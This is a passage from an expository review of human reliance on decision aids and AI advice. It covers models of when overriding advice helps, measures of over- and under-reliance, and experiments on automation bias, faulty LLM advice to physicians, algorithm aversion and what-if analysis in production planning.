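The user follows the robust recommendations, which gives 64 right decisions, and decides alone on the 28 fragile cases. If they are right on 60% of those, they add 16.8 and finish with 80.8. If they are right on 50%, they finish with 78. Always following the aid gives 80. So although probing casts doubt on three-fifths of the aid's errors and only a fifth of its good advice, the user gains just 0.8 right decisions per hundred in the first case and loses two in the second.

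To see why, let p be the aid's accuracy on the fragile cases and q the user's accuracy on the same cases. Both ways of deciding give 64 right answers on the robust cases, so only the fragile ones make a difference:

total with probing − total from always following the aid = 28 × (q − p)

The user gains only if q is greater than p, which here is 16 ÷ 28, or about 57%. The aid's overall accuracy of 80% isn't part of this comparison. A user who is much less accurate than the aid overall can therefore still improve on it, and one who is more accurate overall can still do harm if they find the fragile cases hard. Those cases may well be hard, since recommendations are often fragile because the options are nearly equal.

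*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) classifies decisions by whether the person followed the advice and whether the advice was right. Its equations imply the same condition, that a person does better than the aid only if they override more wrong recommendations than right ones. If the user here is 60% accurate on fragile cases, both when the aid is right and when it is wrong, they override 7.2 wrong recommendations and 6.4 right ones, for the same gain of 0.8.

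The result is worse if fragility is unrelated to error. Suppose the user marks 20 of 100 recommendations as fragile and 16 of them are right. The aid is then 80% accurate on fragile cases, just as it is elsewhere. A user who is 60% accurate gets 64 of the other 80 cases right by following the aid and 12 of the fragile 20 by deciding alone, for a total of 76. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the general rule in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. If nobody can tell the aid's errors from its good advice, users should always follow the aid when it is more accurate on average than they are, and never follow it when it is less accurate.

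It is also harder to improve decisions by probing when the aid is more reliable. The next table holds the quality of probing fixed, with the user always marking 60% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones.

| Aid's reliability | Fragile cases where the aid is right | Fragile cases where the aid is wrong | Accuracy the user must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| 80% | 16 | 12 | 57% |
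| 90% | 18 | 6 | 75% |
| 95% | 19 | 3 | 86% |

In the fragile cases, tossing a coin would be better than following the least reliable aid, and doing the opposite of what that aid recommends would be right two times in three. With the most reliable aid, users must be right on 86% of the fragile cases to avoid making decisions worse.

#### What the arguments do to the numbers

Knowledge of one's own case raises q, and further investigation can raise it a good deal more. If a user of the earlier aid, which is right 80% of the time, orders a survey for each of the 28 fragile cases and so gets 90% of them right, the total is 64 + 25.2 = 89.2. Surveying 28 cases picked at random would have brought the total to only 82.8, because the aid would already have been right on 22.4 of them. Most of the gain therefore comes from knowing which cases to survey, and probing helps most in the model when it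 guides further investigation in this way.

Adjusting assumptions to get a preferred answer lowers q. If users call advice fragile simply because they dislike it, p also rises back towards 80%. An omitted factor, by contrast, tends to leave wrong advice looking robust. Even a user who judged every fragile case correctly would get only 92 right, because they would accept the eight wrong recommendations that passed the test. Calling those eight "robust" may also do harm. If the label stops the user from catching just one error they would otherwise have noticed, the loss more than cancels the gain of 0.8.

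The model counts every error equally. If most fragile cases are close calls, second-guessing the aid on them will neither gain nor lose much money, and the time spent probing is more likely to outweigh the benefit.

### How researchers measure reliance

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether people have used an aid well, because people who use it quite differently can have similar scores. If someone who accepts all of an aid's advice is right 80% of the time, someone who rejects 36% of the wrong advice and 8% of the right advice is right 80.8% of the time. An experimenter would need about 40,000 independent decisions in each group to distinguish these scores at 5% significance and 80% power.

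Agreement with the aid is also a poor guide unless the experimenter knows what people would have decided without it. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants decided before seeing the advice and could then revise their decision.

Suppose two participants each get 60 of the 100 decisions right before they see any advice, and their errors are unrelated to the aid's. Each will initially agree with the aid in 56 cases (48 where the participant and the aid are both right, and 8 where both are wrong). In the other 44, the aid is right 32 times and the participant 12 times. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases of initial agreement, because nobody can tell whether a person who began and ended with the aid's answer relied on the aid or on themselves. They calculate separately how often people switch to correct advice and how often they keep their own correct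 answer when the advice is wrong.

| | Participant A | Participant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switches to right advice | 24 of 32 (75%) | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| Keeps own right answer against wrong advice | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Switches in all disagreements | 30 of 44 (68%) | 30 of 44 (68%) |
| Final agreement with the aid | 86% | 86% |
| Right final decisions | 78 | 72 |

A and B have the same switch rate (the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the aid's answer) and the same overall agreement. But B makes six fewer right decisions, because B is less likely than A to take good advice and more likely to take bad advice, as the first two rows show. Neither does as well as someone who always follows the aid.

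The over-reliance rate also depends on its denominator. Participant A ends up accepting 14 of the aid's 20 errors, or 70%, counting the 8 cases where they made the same mistake as the aid from the start. Without those 8 cases, the rate is 6 of 12, or 50%. Raees and Papangelis give a formula for over-reliance that divides the 6 by all 44 disagreements, for a rate of 14%. A researcher could report any of these figures as over-reliance, so comparing rates from different experiments is risky.

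One experiment shows why the rates should be kept separate. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched to right advice more often when the AI's explanation included similar examples than when it only highlighted the features behind the prediction. But the people who saw examples kept their own right answers against wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates are imprecise (the first could be anything from 0.3% to 32.9%, the second from 1.0% to 24.6%), and the experiment couldn't establish whether the examples made the AI's net influence good or bad.

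In the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points when people saw only the overall recommendation, and by 3.8 points when they also saw the separate verdicts. As with the separate verdicts, this was probably because people followed more advice, most of which was right. They didn't become better at catching errors, rejecting 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance.

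Schoeffer and colleagues object to asking for an initial decision at all, because people may cling to their first answer and many real decisions don't begin with an unaided judgement. The evidence on how much this matters is unclear. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which some participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested before seeing an AI's prediction, and others saw it straight away. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. The reanalysis suggests that the scores the two groups could have achieved differed, so similar accuracy may not mean they used the advice equally well.

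#### How well could the participants have done?

Guo and colleagues compare people's results with two reference scores. The baseline is the score from always following the aid or from never following it, whichever is higher, and is 80 in the example above. The benchmark is the expected score of a perfectly rational person who sees the case, their own first answer and the aid's recommendation, and then chooses which answer to use. If the only useful clue in a case is whether the recommendation is fragile, this person would follow robust recommendations and keep their own answer when the recommendation is fragile, for an expected score of 80.8. The person and aid together can therefore add at most 0.8 to the baseline.

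To reach the benchmark, a person would switch in 30.4 of the 44 disagreements. Participants A and B each switch in 30, so their overall level of reliance is almost ideal. The best possible score with exactly 30 switches is about 80.5, so switching slightly too rarely accounts for only 0.3 of a decision of their shortfall. The rest is discrimination loss, from following the aid in the wrong cases, which is about 2.5 decisions for A and 8.5 for B. B needs a way to find out which recommendations to doubt, which probing is supposed to provide. Just telling B that the aid makes mistakes would help little.

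Some over-reliance is unavoidable by this standard. Even the rational person accepts 12.8 of the 20 wrong recommendations, or 64%, because in those cases either the advice looks robust or their own judgement is wrong too. For similar reasons, Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by outcomes. They consider it appropriate for an uncertain person who is right 60% of the time to follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the AI turns out to be wrong. This seems a fair way to judge people, but experimenters still need to count the errors that people accept, because a wrong decision does the same harm whether or not it was reasonable.

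With more than two options, rejecting wrong advice no longer guarantees a right decision. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right on 10% of images in a task with 1,000 labels, and two people who can always tell when it is right. One of them is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%. Their final scores are 82% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80) and 55%, although both rely on the AI in the same way. The condition q > p still holds in such tasks.

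#### Ratings of trust, and what probing adds

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and one can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues observe that a customer might distrust a bank adviser but still conclude that the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but turn down one recommendation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI agreed with it more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), and their ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. This correlation, however strong, could not show whether people agreed with the AI when it was right.

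Longer tasks may have no single recommendation to accept or reject. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how many steps a person would have needed without the AI and calculate the share of those steps that it saved. They tested this score on 40 software developers, expecting those with less time to rely on AI more. The score averaged 0.451 for developers with one hour and 0.308 for those with four (p = 0.018), while self-reported mental load hardly differed. A simpler measure, the share of AI-written code that developers kept, also rose under time pressure, from 0.052 to 0.152, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). With only 20 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the new score is better than the simpler measure.

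Probing creates a similar difficulty even for a single yes-or-no decision. An owner who enters 600 for the damage and then accepts "do not buy" has followed the revised recommendation and rejected the original one. An experimenter who compares the decision only with the final screen will record agreement and miss that the owner caught an error. The aid therefore has to save its original recommendation. To separate the effect of the sliders from that of the advice, the experimenter must also either record each participant's decision after the advice but before any probing, or randomly assign some participants to see the same advice without sliders.

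## Experiments on accepting wrong advice

Experiments since the 1990s show that people often miss a decision aid's mistakes, even when the evidence against the aid is on the same screen, so sliders that let them test its assumptions might be useful.

### A cockpit monitor that sometimes failed

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the founding experiment, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, gives the details. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. They gave most of their attention to keeping a marker on a moving target with a joystick. Meanwhile they had to watch four gauges and a map, and press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them did this unaided, and the other half had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended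 a response.

The monitor was right on 88 of 100 events. It stayed silent on six that called for a response, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students who had it knew that it could fail in either way and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Skitka distinguishes two errors, both forms of over-reliance. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the aid didn't alert them to it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. With an aid that responds only when consulted, like the flood-barrier program, the main risk is commission errors.

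| | With the monitor | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events missed when the monitor was silent (of 6) | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Over all 100 events, the students with the monitor gave five more correct responses than those without it. Skitka and colleagues say in their published summary that the students without the monitor out-performed those with it, but that is true only of the events where the monitor failed. The students with the monitor still gained very little from their gauges. Someone who obeyed the monitor blindly would have scored 88, and the students beat that by less than one event in a hundred. Using the gauges to catch the monitor's twelve failures could have brought the score close to 100.

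On average, the students underrated the monitor. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they underrated its instructions by a similar amount. Students who gave higher estimates of its error rate made fewer errors themselves, but this may only be because people who checked more often noticed more of its failures.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would also show a fire. Almost all of them shut the engine down, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that some airline pilots "remembered"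 expected warning signs that had never appeared, so we should be careful with users' accounts of what they checked.

#### Telling people to check

The simplest remedy is to tell people to verify the aid's advice. Skitka tested this with another 144 students, who flew the simulator alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. In training, one group learned that they could check the monitor, a second learned that they had to, and a third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

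The prompt, the order to verify and a second crew member each made no detectable difference. Learning about the errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six under the ordinary training to 2.59, which means these students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The training about errors had no detectable effect on how many unannounced events they missed.

Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, but this made no significant difference either. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

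### How reliable an aid has to be

The students' monitor improved their overall score despite its failures, but an aid that is wrong too often can make people do worse than they would without it. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and estimated that this happens when the aid's reliability falls below about 70%. They used only experiments in which people could see all the raw data and knew that the aid was imperfect.

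Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis with stricter methods for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The agency wanted to know whether a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show on air traffic controllers' radar screens. Across 12 studies, the benefit of an aid rose with its reliability, and the crossover from harm to benefit came at 65%. However, the 95% confidence interval, 39% to 72%, is too wide to give designers a precise rule.

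They also had difficulty measuring reliability. The program is right whenever it stays silent about two aircraft that are in no danger of meeting, and a busy sky contains many such pairs. The program's reliability was above that interval when Rein and colleagues counted a large set of these correct silences, and below it when they counted none. A reliability figure for an alarm therefore means little unless we know how many easy cases it includes. We also have no good reason to expect the same threshold for every task, since people's own accuracy varies between tasks.

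The more recent *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, by Bartlett and McCarley, is consistent with a crossover somewhere in this region. Participants decided whether a signal was present, either alone or with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's ability to tell signal from no signal, but the 60% aid did not. Participants generally gave the aid too little weight, which hurt their performance most when the aid was good. With the 60% aid, ignoring much of its advice was closer to the right strategy.

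### Why rare failures are harder to catch

People check an aid less as it becomes more accurate. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled experiments in which operators could act on an alarm at once or look at further information first. Operators more often obeyed alarms without checking when more of the alarms were genuine, and more often accepted silence without checking when it was a more reliable sign of safety.

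This means that users may accept a larger share of a better aid's errors. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time and its user checks half of its recommendations. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 200 are wrong and the user accepts 100 of them. Now suppose a better aid is right 98% of the time and the user checks only 5% of its recommendations. Out of 1,000, 20 are wrong and the user accepts 19 of them. The user is far better off with the second aid, even though they catch one error in twenty instead of one in two.

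Checking less may be sensible. If a check costs £1 and catching an error saves £20, a check on the first aid saves £4 on average and a check on the second saves 40p, so the user should stop checking the second aid. If catching an error saves £1,000, a check on the second aid saves £20 on average, and the user should check everything. Problems arise when people learn not to check while errors are cheap and keep the habit when errors are expensive. They also get little practice in recognising rare failures.

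It is less clear that a better aid can make final decisions worse. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, discusses a study in which recruiters with a less accurate AI did better than recruiters with a more accurate one, as might happen if a good aid makes people lazy. He points out that the study measured decision quality by the recruiters' confidence ratings, and that the result only just reached statistical significance once the analysis included extra controls. This is weak evidence for making an aid less accurate to keep its users attentive.

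We can't learn much about very rare failures from laboratory experiments, because a participant who sees 30 cases has to meet several errors for the researcher to measure anything. The students' monitor failed on 12% of events, and in some of the medical experiments described below the advice was wrong in 30% or 50% of cases. People accepted a lot of bad advice even from aids that failed this often, so we should expect them to catch an even smaller share of the errors of an aid that fails once in a thousand cases.

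### Rejecting an aid after seeing it err

People can also rely too little on an aid. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well MBA students would do, and paid them for accuracy. Before the paid forecasts, participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on human judgement. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

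Differences between the two experiments may explain why people over-relied on one aid and abandoned the other. The students with the cockpit monitor were busy with a joystick task, and checking each instruction took attention away from it. The forecasters had no other task, had just received feedback on the model's errors, and had to make a single deliberate choice about whether to use the model. People may still follow an aid when they are busy, even if they would reject it after considering its record.

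In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tried letting people adjust a model's forecasts. Many more chose to use the model when they could change its output, even slightly. Allowing larger changes made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some say in the forecast but cared less about how much.

This looks like good news for sliders, but did the adjustments make the forecasts more accurate? People who were allowed to adjust did make better forecasts than people who had to take the model or leave it. However, many of those in the second group had left it, so the comparison is partly between an adjusted model and no model at all. Some made-up numbers show how misleading this can be:

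| | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| The model alone | 18 |
| The model after a person adjusts it | 19 |
| A person alone | 24 |

If a third of people accept the model when they can't adjust it, the average error in that group is 22. If three-quarters accept it when they can adjust it, the average error is about 20.3. Letting people adjust the model improves the forecasts entirely because more people accept it, even though their adjustments make it less accurate on average. Someone who would have used the model anyway is better off without the ability to adjust it.

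Adjusting an output also differs from probing. An owner who dislikes the flood aid's estimate of 80 can overwrite it with 50 without giving a reason. To reach 50 by probing, they have to enter a specific claim about the flood chance, the barrier or the damage, which somebody could check. The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues therefore suggest that sliders would make people more willing to use an aid, but they provide little evidence about whether people would use the sliders well.

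People also underuse good aids in tasks without such a choice. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* compared people's performance with several mathematical models of how they might combine their own judgement with an aid's. The aid would be right about 93% of the time if half the cases contained signals and it favoured neither answer. It also showed how certain its judgement was. People using it performed about as badly as the least efficient models predicted, and combined the information much less efficiently than pairs of people working together.

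### Remedies

The car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues has already given one reason to doubt the most obvious remedy, which is to explain the advice. Medical evidence gives another. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect.

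Explanations don't help people who don't read them critically, so cognitive forcing is meant to make people think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people choose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier, with help from a simulated AI. Depending on the forcing design, people had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or click to ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw a suggestion and explanation immediately, though they still accepted some.

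Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which may make those designs hard to sell. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. An optional slider could have the same limitation, perhaps to a greater degree, because other people can ignore it.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued instead that people decide whether to check advice by weighing the effort against what they might gain. In five experiments with 731 participants, the task was mostly to find the way out of a maze with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer quick to check, but not when checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the maze. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification.

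If that is right, sliders should help most when the user can check an assumption with little effort or expense. An owner who knows roughly what the stock is worth can use the switching value for the damage immediately, but one who must pay for a valuation may decide to trust the aid.

#### Support that depends on the user's trust

These designs all treat every user the same way throughout. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, varied the support according to how much the user trusted the AI at the time. Lay people answered school science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, each working through 30 problems. For each problem, they gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and could then change their answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

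When doctors began a problem with high trust in the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. So Srinivasan and Thomason showed users an argument for the AI's answer when trust was low and an argument against it when trust was high. In the most successful settings, this reduced inappropriate reliance by 38% and raised accuracy by 20%. Making users pause when their trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but pauses did not reduce under-reliance.

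This result is promising because the approach addresses both errors, which a general warning can't, but it may be hard to use outside the laboratory. Participants reported their trust after every problem, and Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't infer it accurately enough from behaviour alone. Participants also learned the right answer each time, which helped them base their trust on the AI's record. The owner of a flood barrier may wait decades for such feedback. The doctor groups were also small, with 20 doctors in each condition, and doctors working alone were right slightly more often (74%) than the AI (71%). Many real aids are now better than their users, and support that teaches people to doubt those aids could do more harm.

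### Physicians given faulty advice

Students and online workers might take bad advice because they have little at stake. Physicians know their subject and have a professional duty to check advice, so experiments with them are a harder test of whether people accept advice that is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have led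 the radiologists to accept wrong ones more often than they would from a product with a mixed reputation.

More recent trials use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which researchers randomly assigned 44 physicians to two groups of 22. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group had the original recommendations, and the other had versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

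The group with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with faulty advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores average all six cases, so the loss on the three cases with faulty advice was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI. The faulty advice therefore lowered scores even though consulting the AI was optional and some participants didn't do so.

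The trial shows that errors in the advice carried over into the physicians' answers despite the training. It had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with a half-wrong aid than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another experiment that did make this comparison, in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than with no AI recommendations.

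A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. Three of the six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, beside each case, a traffic-light symbol with an accuracy rating averaged from the judgements of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

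Unlike the word "Verify" on the students' screen, the traffic light changes with the case, so it can show physicians where to look. That may be why it worked when the general prompt did not. But the physicians also received what amounts to a second opinion from three more models, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from that extra information and how much from prompting people to think.

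#### Citations as a reason to believe

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, give the most detailed account of how physicians decide which advice to take. They built CORA, a language model that searches medical sources and cites them. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could change their own answers. The researchers planted none of CORA's errors.

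Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. What they did when exactly one of them and CORA was right depended heavily on the citations:

| | Took CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged at least one citation supportive | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Judged no citation supportive | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
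| All | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

Chanda and colleagues emphasise the danger in the second column. When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The study didn't randomly assign citations to answers, so this doesn't prove that the citations caused the change. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to think its citations supported it.

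The same counts show that rejecting good advice was a larger problem than accepting wrong advice. The physicians turned down CORA's right answer 61 times and gave up their own right answer for its wrong one 17 times. The counts also imply that CORA alone was right on 644 of the 736 answers (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher by always following it.

CORA was right on only 65.8% of the questions where most physicians found no citation to support it, compared with 92.9% of the others, so a missing citation was a warning sign. But in the 75 disagreements in the second row of the table, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25. As in the model of a hundred decisions, a missing citation was a better reason to look something up than to overrule the aid.

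Physicians have underused good advice in randomised trials as well. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 along with their usual resources. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports, those with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, physicians improved with AI whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but they didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

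### Pooled results

Consistent with these results, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The paper pooled over 300 estimates from more than 100 experiments. The average difference was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) in Hedges' g, which measures differences in standard deviations. On a test where scores had a standard deviation of ten points, that would be a shortfall of 2.3 points.

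Working together improved on people alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own. One likely reason is that the person usually makes the final decision and tends to stick with their own answer. This does little harm if they are the better judge, and they can still take some good advice, but if the AI is better, they end up rejecting good advice. Results also varied with the type of task, with losses when the task was to make a decision and better results when it was to create something, such as a piece of text.

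Most of these experiments are old by the standards of AI, so the 2024 average can't be a guide to current systems. A later analysis by Vaccaro and Almaatouq (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, automatically adds new experiments as they appear. It also finds that, on average, people with AI do significantly better than people alone, but significantly worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. As AI systems improve, the AI will be the better judge in more decisions, and those are the decisions in which people's interventions have tended to do harm.

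Despite these averages, people may still have a place in the decision. Relying on the better of the two requires knowing in advance which one that is, and an owner choosing a flood-barrier program may have no idea. In medicine, acting on the AI's answer without a person often isn't an option. An average over many tasks and displays is also weak evidence about any one display. If sliders helped people in one kind of task and harmed them in another, the effects could cancel out and leave a pooled estimate near zero.

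A single score for each experiment also doesn't show how people responded to right and wrong advice. Scored this way, the CORA experiment would show only that the physicians gave 36 fewer correct answers than the AI alone. The physicians were right 31 times when CORA was wrong, and wrong 67 times when CORA was right. In 61 of those 67 cases they rejected CORA's correct advice, and in the other six they abandoned a correct answer that CORA had also given. A display that prevented half of the 67 errors without affecting the 31 correct answers would bring the physicians almost level with CORA.

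## Experiments on what-if analysis in production planning

Most people in the experiments on wrong advice could accept or reject a recommendation but couldn't change the assumptions behind it. Managers have been able to change such assumptions for decades with what-if analysis in spreadsheets.

People who use what-if analysis tend to like it. In *What-if Analysis for Business Users*, Gathani, Liu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 22 managers, then had them plan advertising spending with a prototype that included sensitivity analysis. The techniques made the managers faster and more confident. The managers also preferred to do the analysis themselves, partly because data analysts were hard to reach and often lacked business knowledge. But these findings are based on the managers' own experience and feedback, which can't show whether their spending plans were any better. Earlier experiments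 suggest that people can sincerely report a benefit they didn't get.

### A factory to run for 24 periods

The most informative of these experiments are the two that Davis and Kottemann published in 1994 as *User Perceptions of Decision Support Effectiveness*. Participants ran a simulated factory for 24 periods and chose the level of production and the size of the workforce in each. They tried to keep down three costs: the cost of changing the workforce, the cost of running it above or below its normal output, and the cost of holding too much or too little stock. All three were quadratic, which means that they rose with the square of the change or the gap. For the workforce, the formula was

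cost = 64.3 × (change in the number of workers)²

Hiring 10 workers at once therefore costs 6,430, and hiring 100 at once costs 643,000. Hiring the 100 in ten separate groups of 10 costs 64,300, a tenth as much. So a planner who expects demand to rise should usually start hiring early and do it gradually.

The what-if tool let participants try out a decision and see what it would cost. Because it reported the cost of one period, it could make gradual hiring look like a mistake. Suppose the factory will need 100 more workers from the tenth period onwards, and that until then each spare worker costs 500 per period. (The 500 is invented, and simpler than the real formula.)

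| | Hire 10 in each of ten periods | Hire 100 in the tenth period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of changing the workforce | 64,300 | 643,000 |
| Cost of spare workers | 225,000 | 0 |
| Total | 289,300 | 643,000 |
| Cost shown in the first period | 11,430 | 0 |

In the first period, the tool shows that hiring ten people costs 11,430 and hiring nobody costs nothing. It shows the same comparison in each of the next eight periods. A planner who picks the cheaper option every time will still be 100 workers short in the tenth period, and hiring them all then costs more than twice as much as the gradual plan. The tool's figures are correct, but they compare costs one period at a time, and the planner needs to know the cost of the whole plan.

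The same display could help a different planner. Someone about to hire 100 people at once would see the 643,000 and might look for something cheaper, such as hiring 50 now and 50 in the next period for 321,500. Such a tool is therefore likely to discourage both expensive overreactions and sensible preparation. Whether it helps a planner depends on which of these they were more likely to do without it.

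### What the managers gained and what they believed

In the first experiment, 45 managers each planned production with and without the tool. Their costs averaged $2.68 million with it and $2.87 million without it, a saving of about 7% that was not statistically significant. The tool lowered costs for 26 managers and raised them for 19. If the tool made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 37% of the time.

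The managers were much more positive about the tool than these results justify. Thirty-nine believed that it had helped them, but only 26 had gained from it, so at least 13 were mistaken. After seeing their results, 14 of the 19 managers who had done worse with the tool still thought it had helped.

When costs rise with the square of a change, a few rash decisions can make up most of the total. A single change of 200 workers adds $2.57 million, nearly as much as the managers' average cost for all 24 periods. A manager who did worse with the tool on one occasion might reasonably have blamed one bad decision and still thought the tool useful in general. The same variability makes it hard to detect a modest benefit with 45 people, so the experiment doesn't show that the tool was useless, but it does show that asking people whether a what-if tool helped them is a poor way to find out.

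In two related studies, participants overestimated how much what-if analysis helped them. Davis, Kottemann and Remus (1991) reported in *What-if analysis and the illusion of control* that it improved performance for about half of their participants and worsened it for the rest in a simulated production scheduling task. All but one said that it had helped, and people kept this mistaken belief even after feedback showed that they had done worse with it. In *Computer-Assisted Decision Making*, Kottemann, Davis and Remus (1994) found that what-if analysis had no significant effect on decision quality, although people took significantly longer with it and thought it significantly more effective than working unaided.

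These studies are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because the same small group of researchers ran them all with the same kind of task. The 1991 study is also a conference paper and may be an early report of work that appeared in a journal in 1994.

### A rule that would have cost far less

In Davis and Kottemann's second experiment, 52 students could also follow a simple decision rule. Following it would have cost $0.47 million, but the students' costs averaged $6.60 million, about 14 times as much.

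At first the students saw no significant difference in effectiveness between the rule and what-if analysis. This suggests that overconfidence can do harm even when a what-if tool has no effect on the quality of a plan, because people who are satisfied with the tool may not look for anything better. In the first experiment, the average difference between planning with the tool and without it was $0.19 million, while the students in the second could have saved more than $6 million by following the rule. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but the gap is so large that neglecting the rule probably mattered much more than any fault in the tool.

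Davis and Kottemann then gave students feedback about the rule, which changed what they believed about it but not how much they used it. So a mistaken belief about the tool's effectiveness can't be the whole explanation. The same is true of Dietvorst's forecasters, who passed over a model they had seen beat a human. Perhaps the students wanted to make the plan themselves, or found it unsatisfying to follow a rule when they could experiment. A manager in a real factory would have a better reason to hesitate, because a rule that works well in a simulation may work badly in an actual business.

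### The illusion of control

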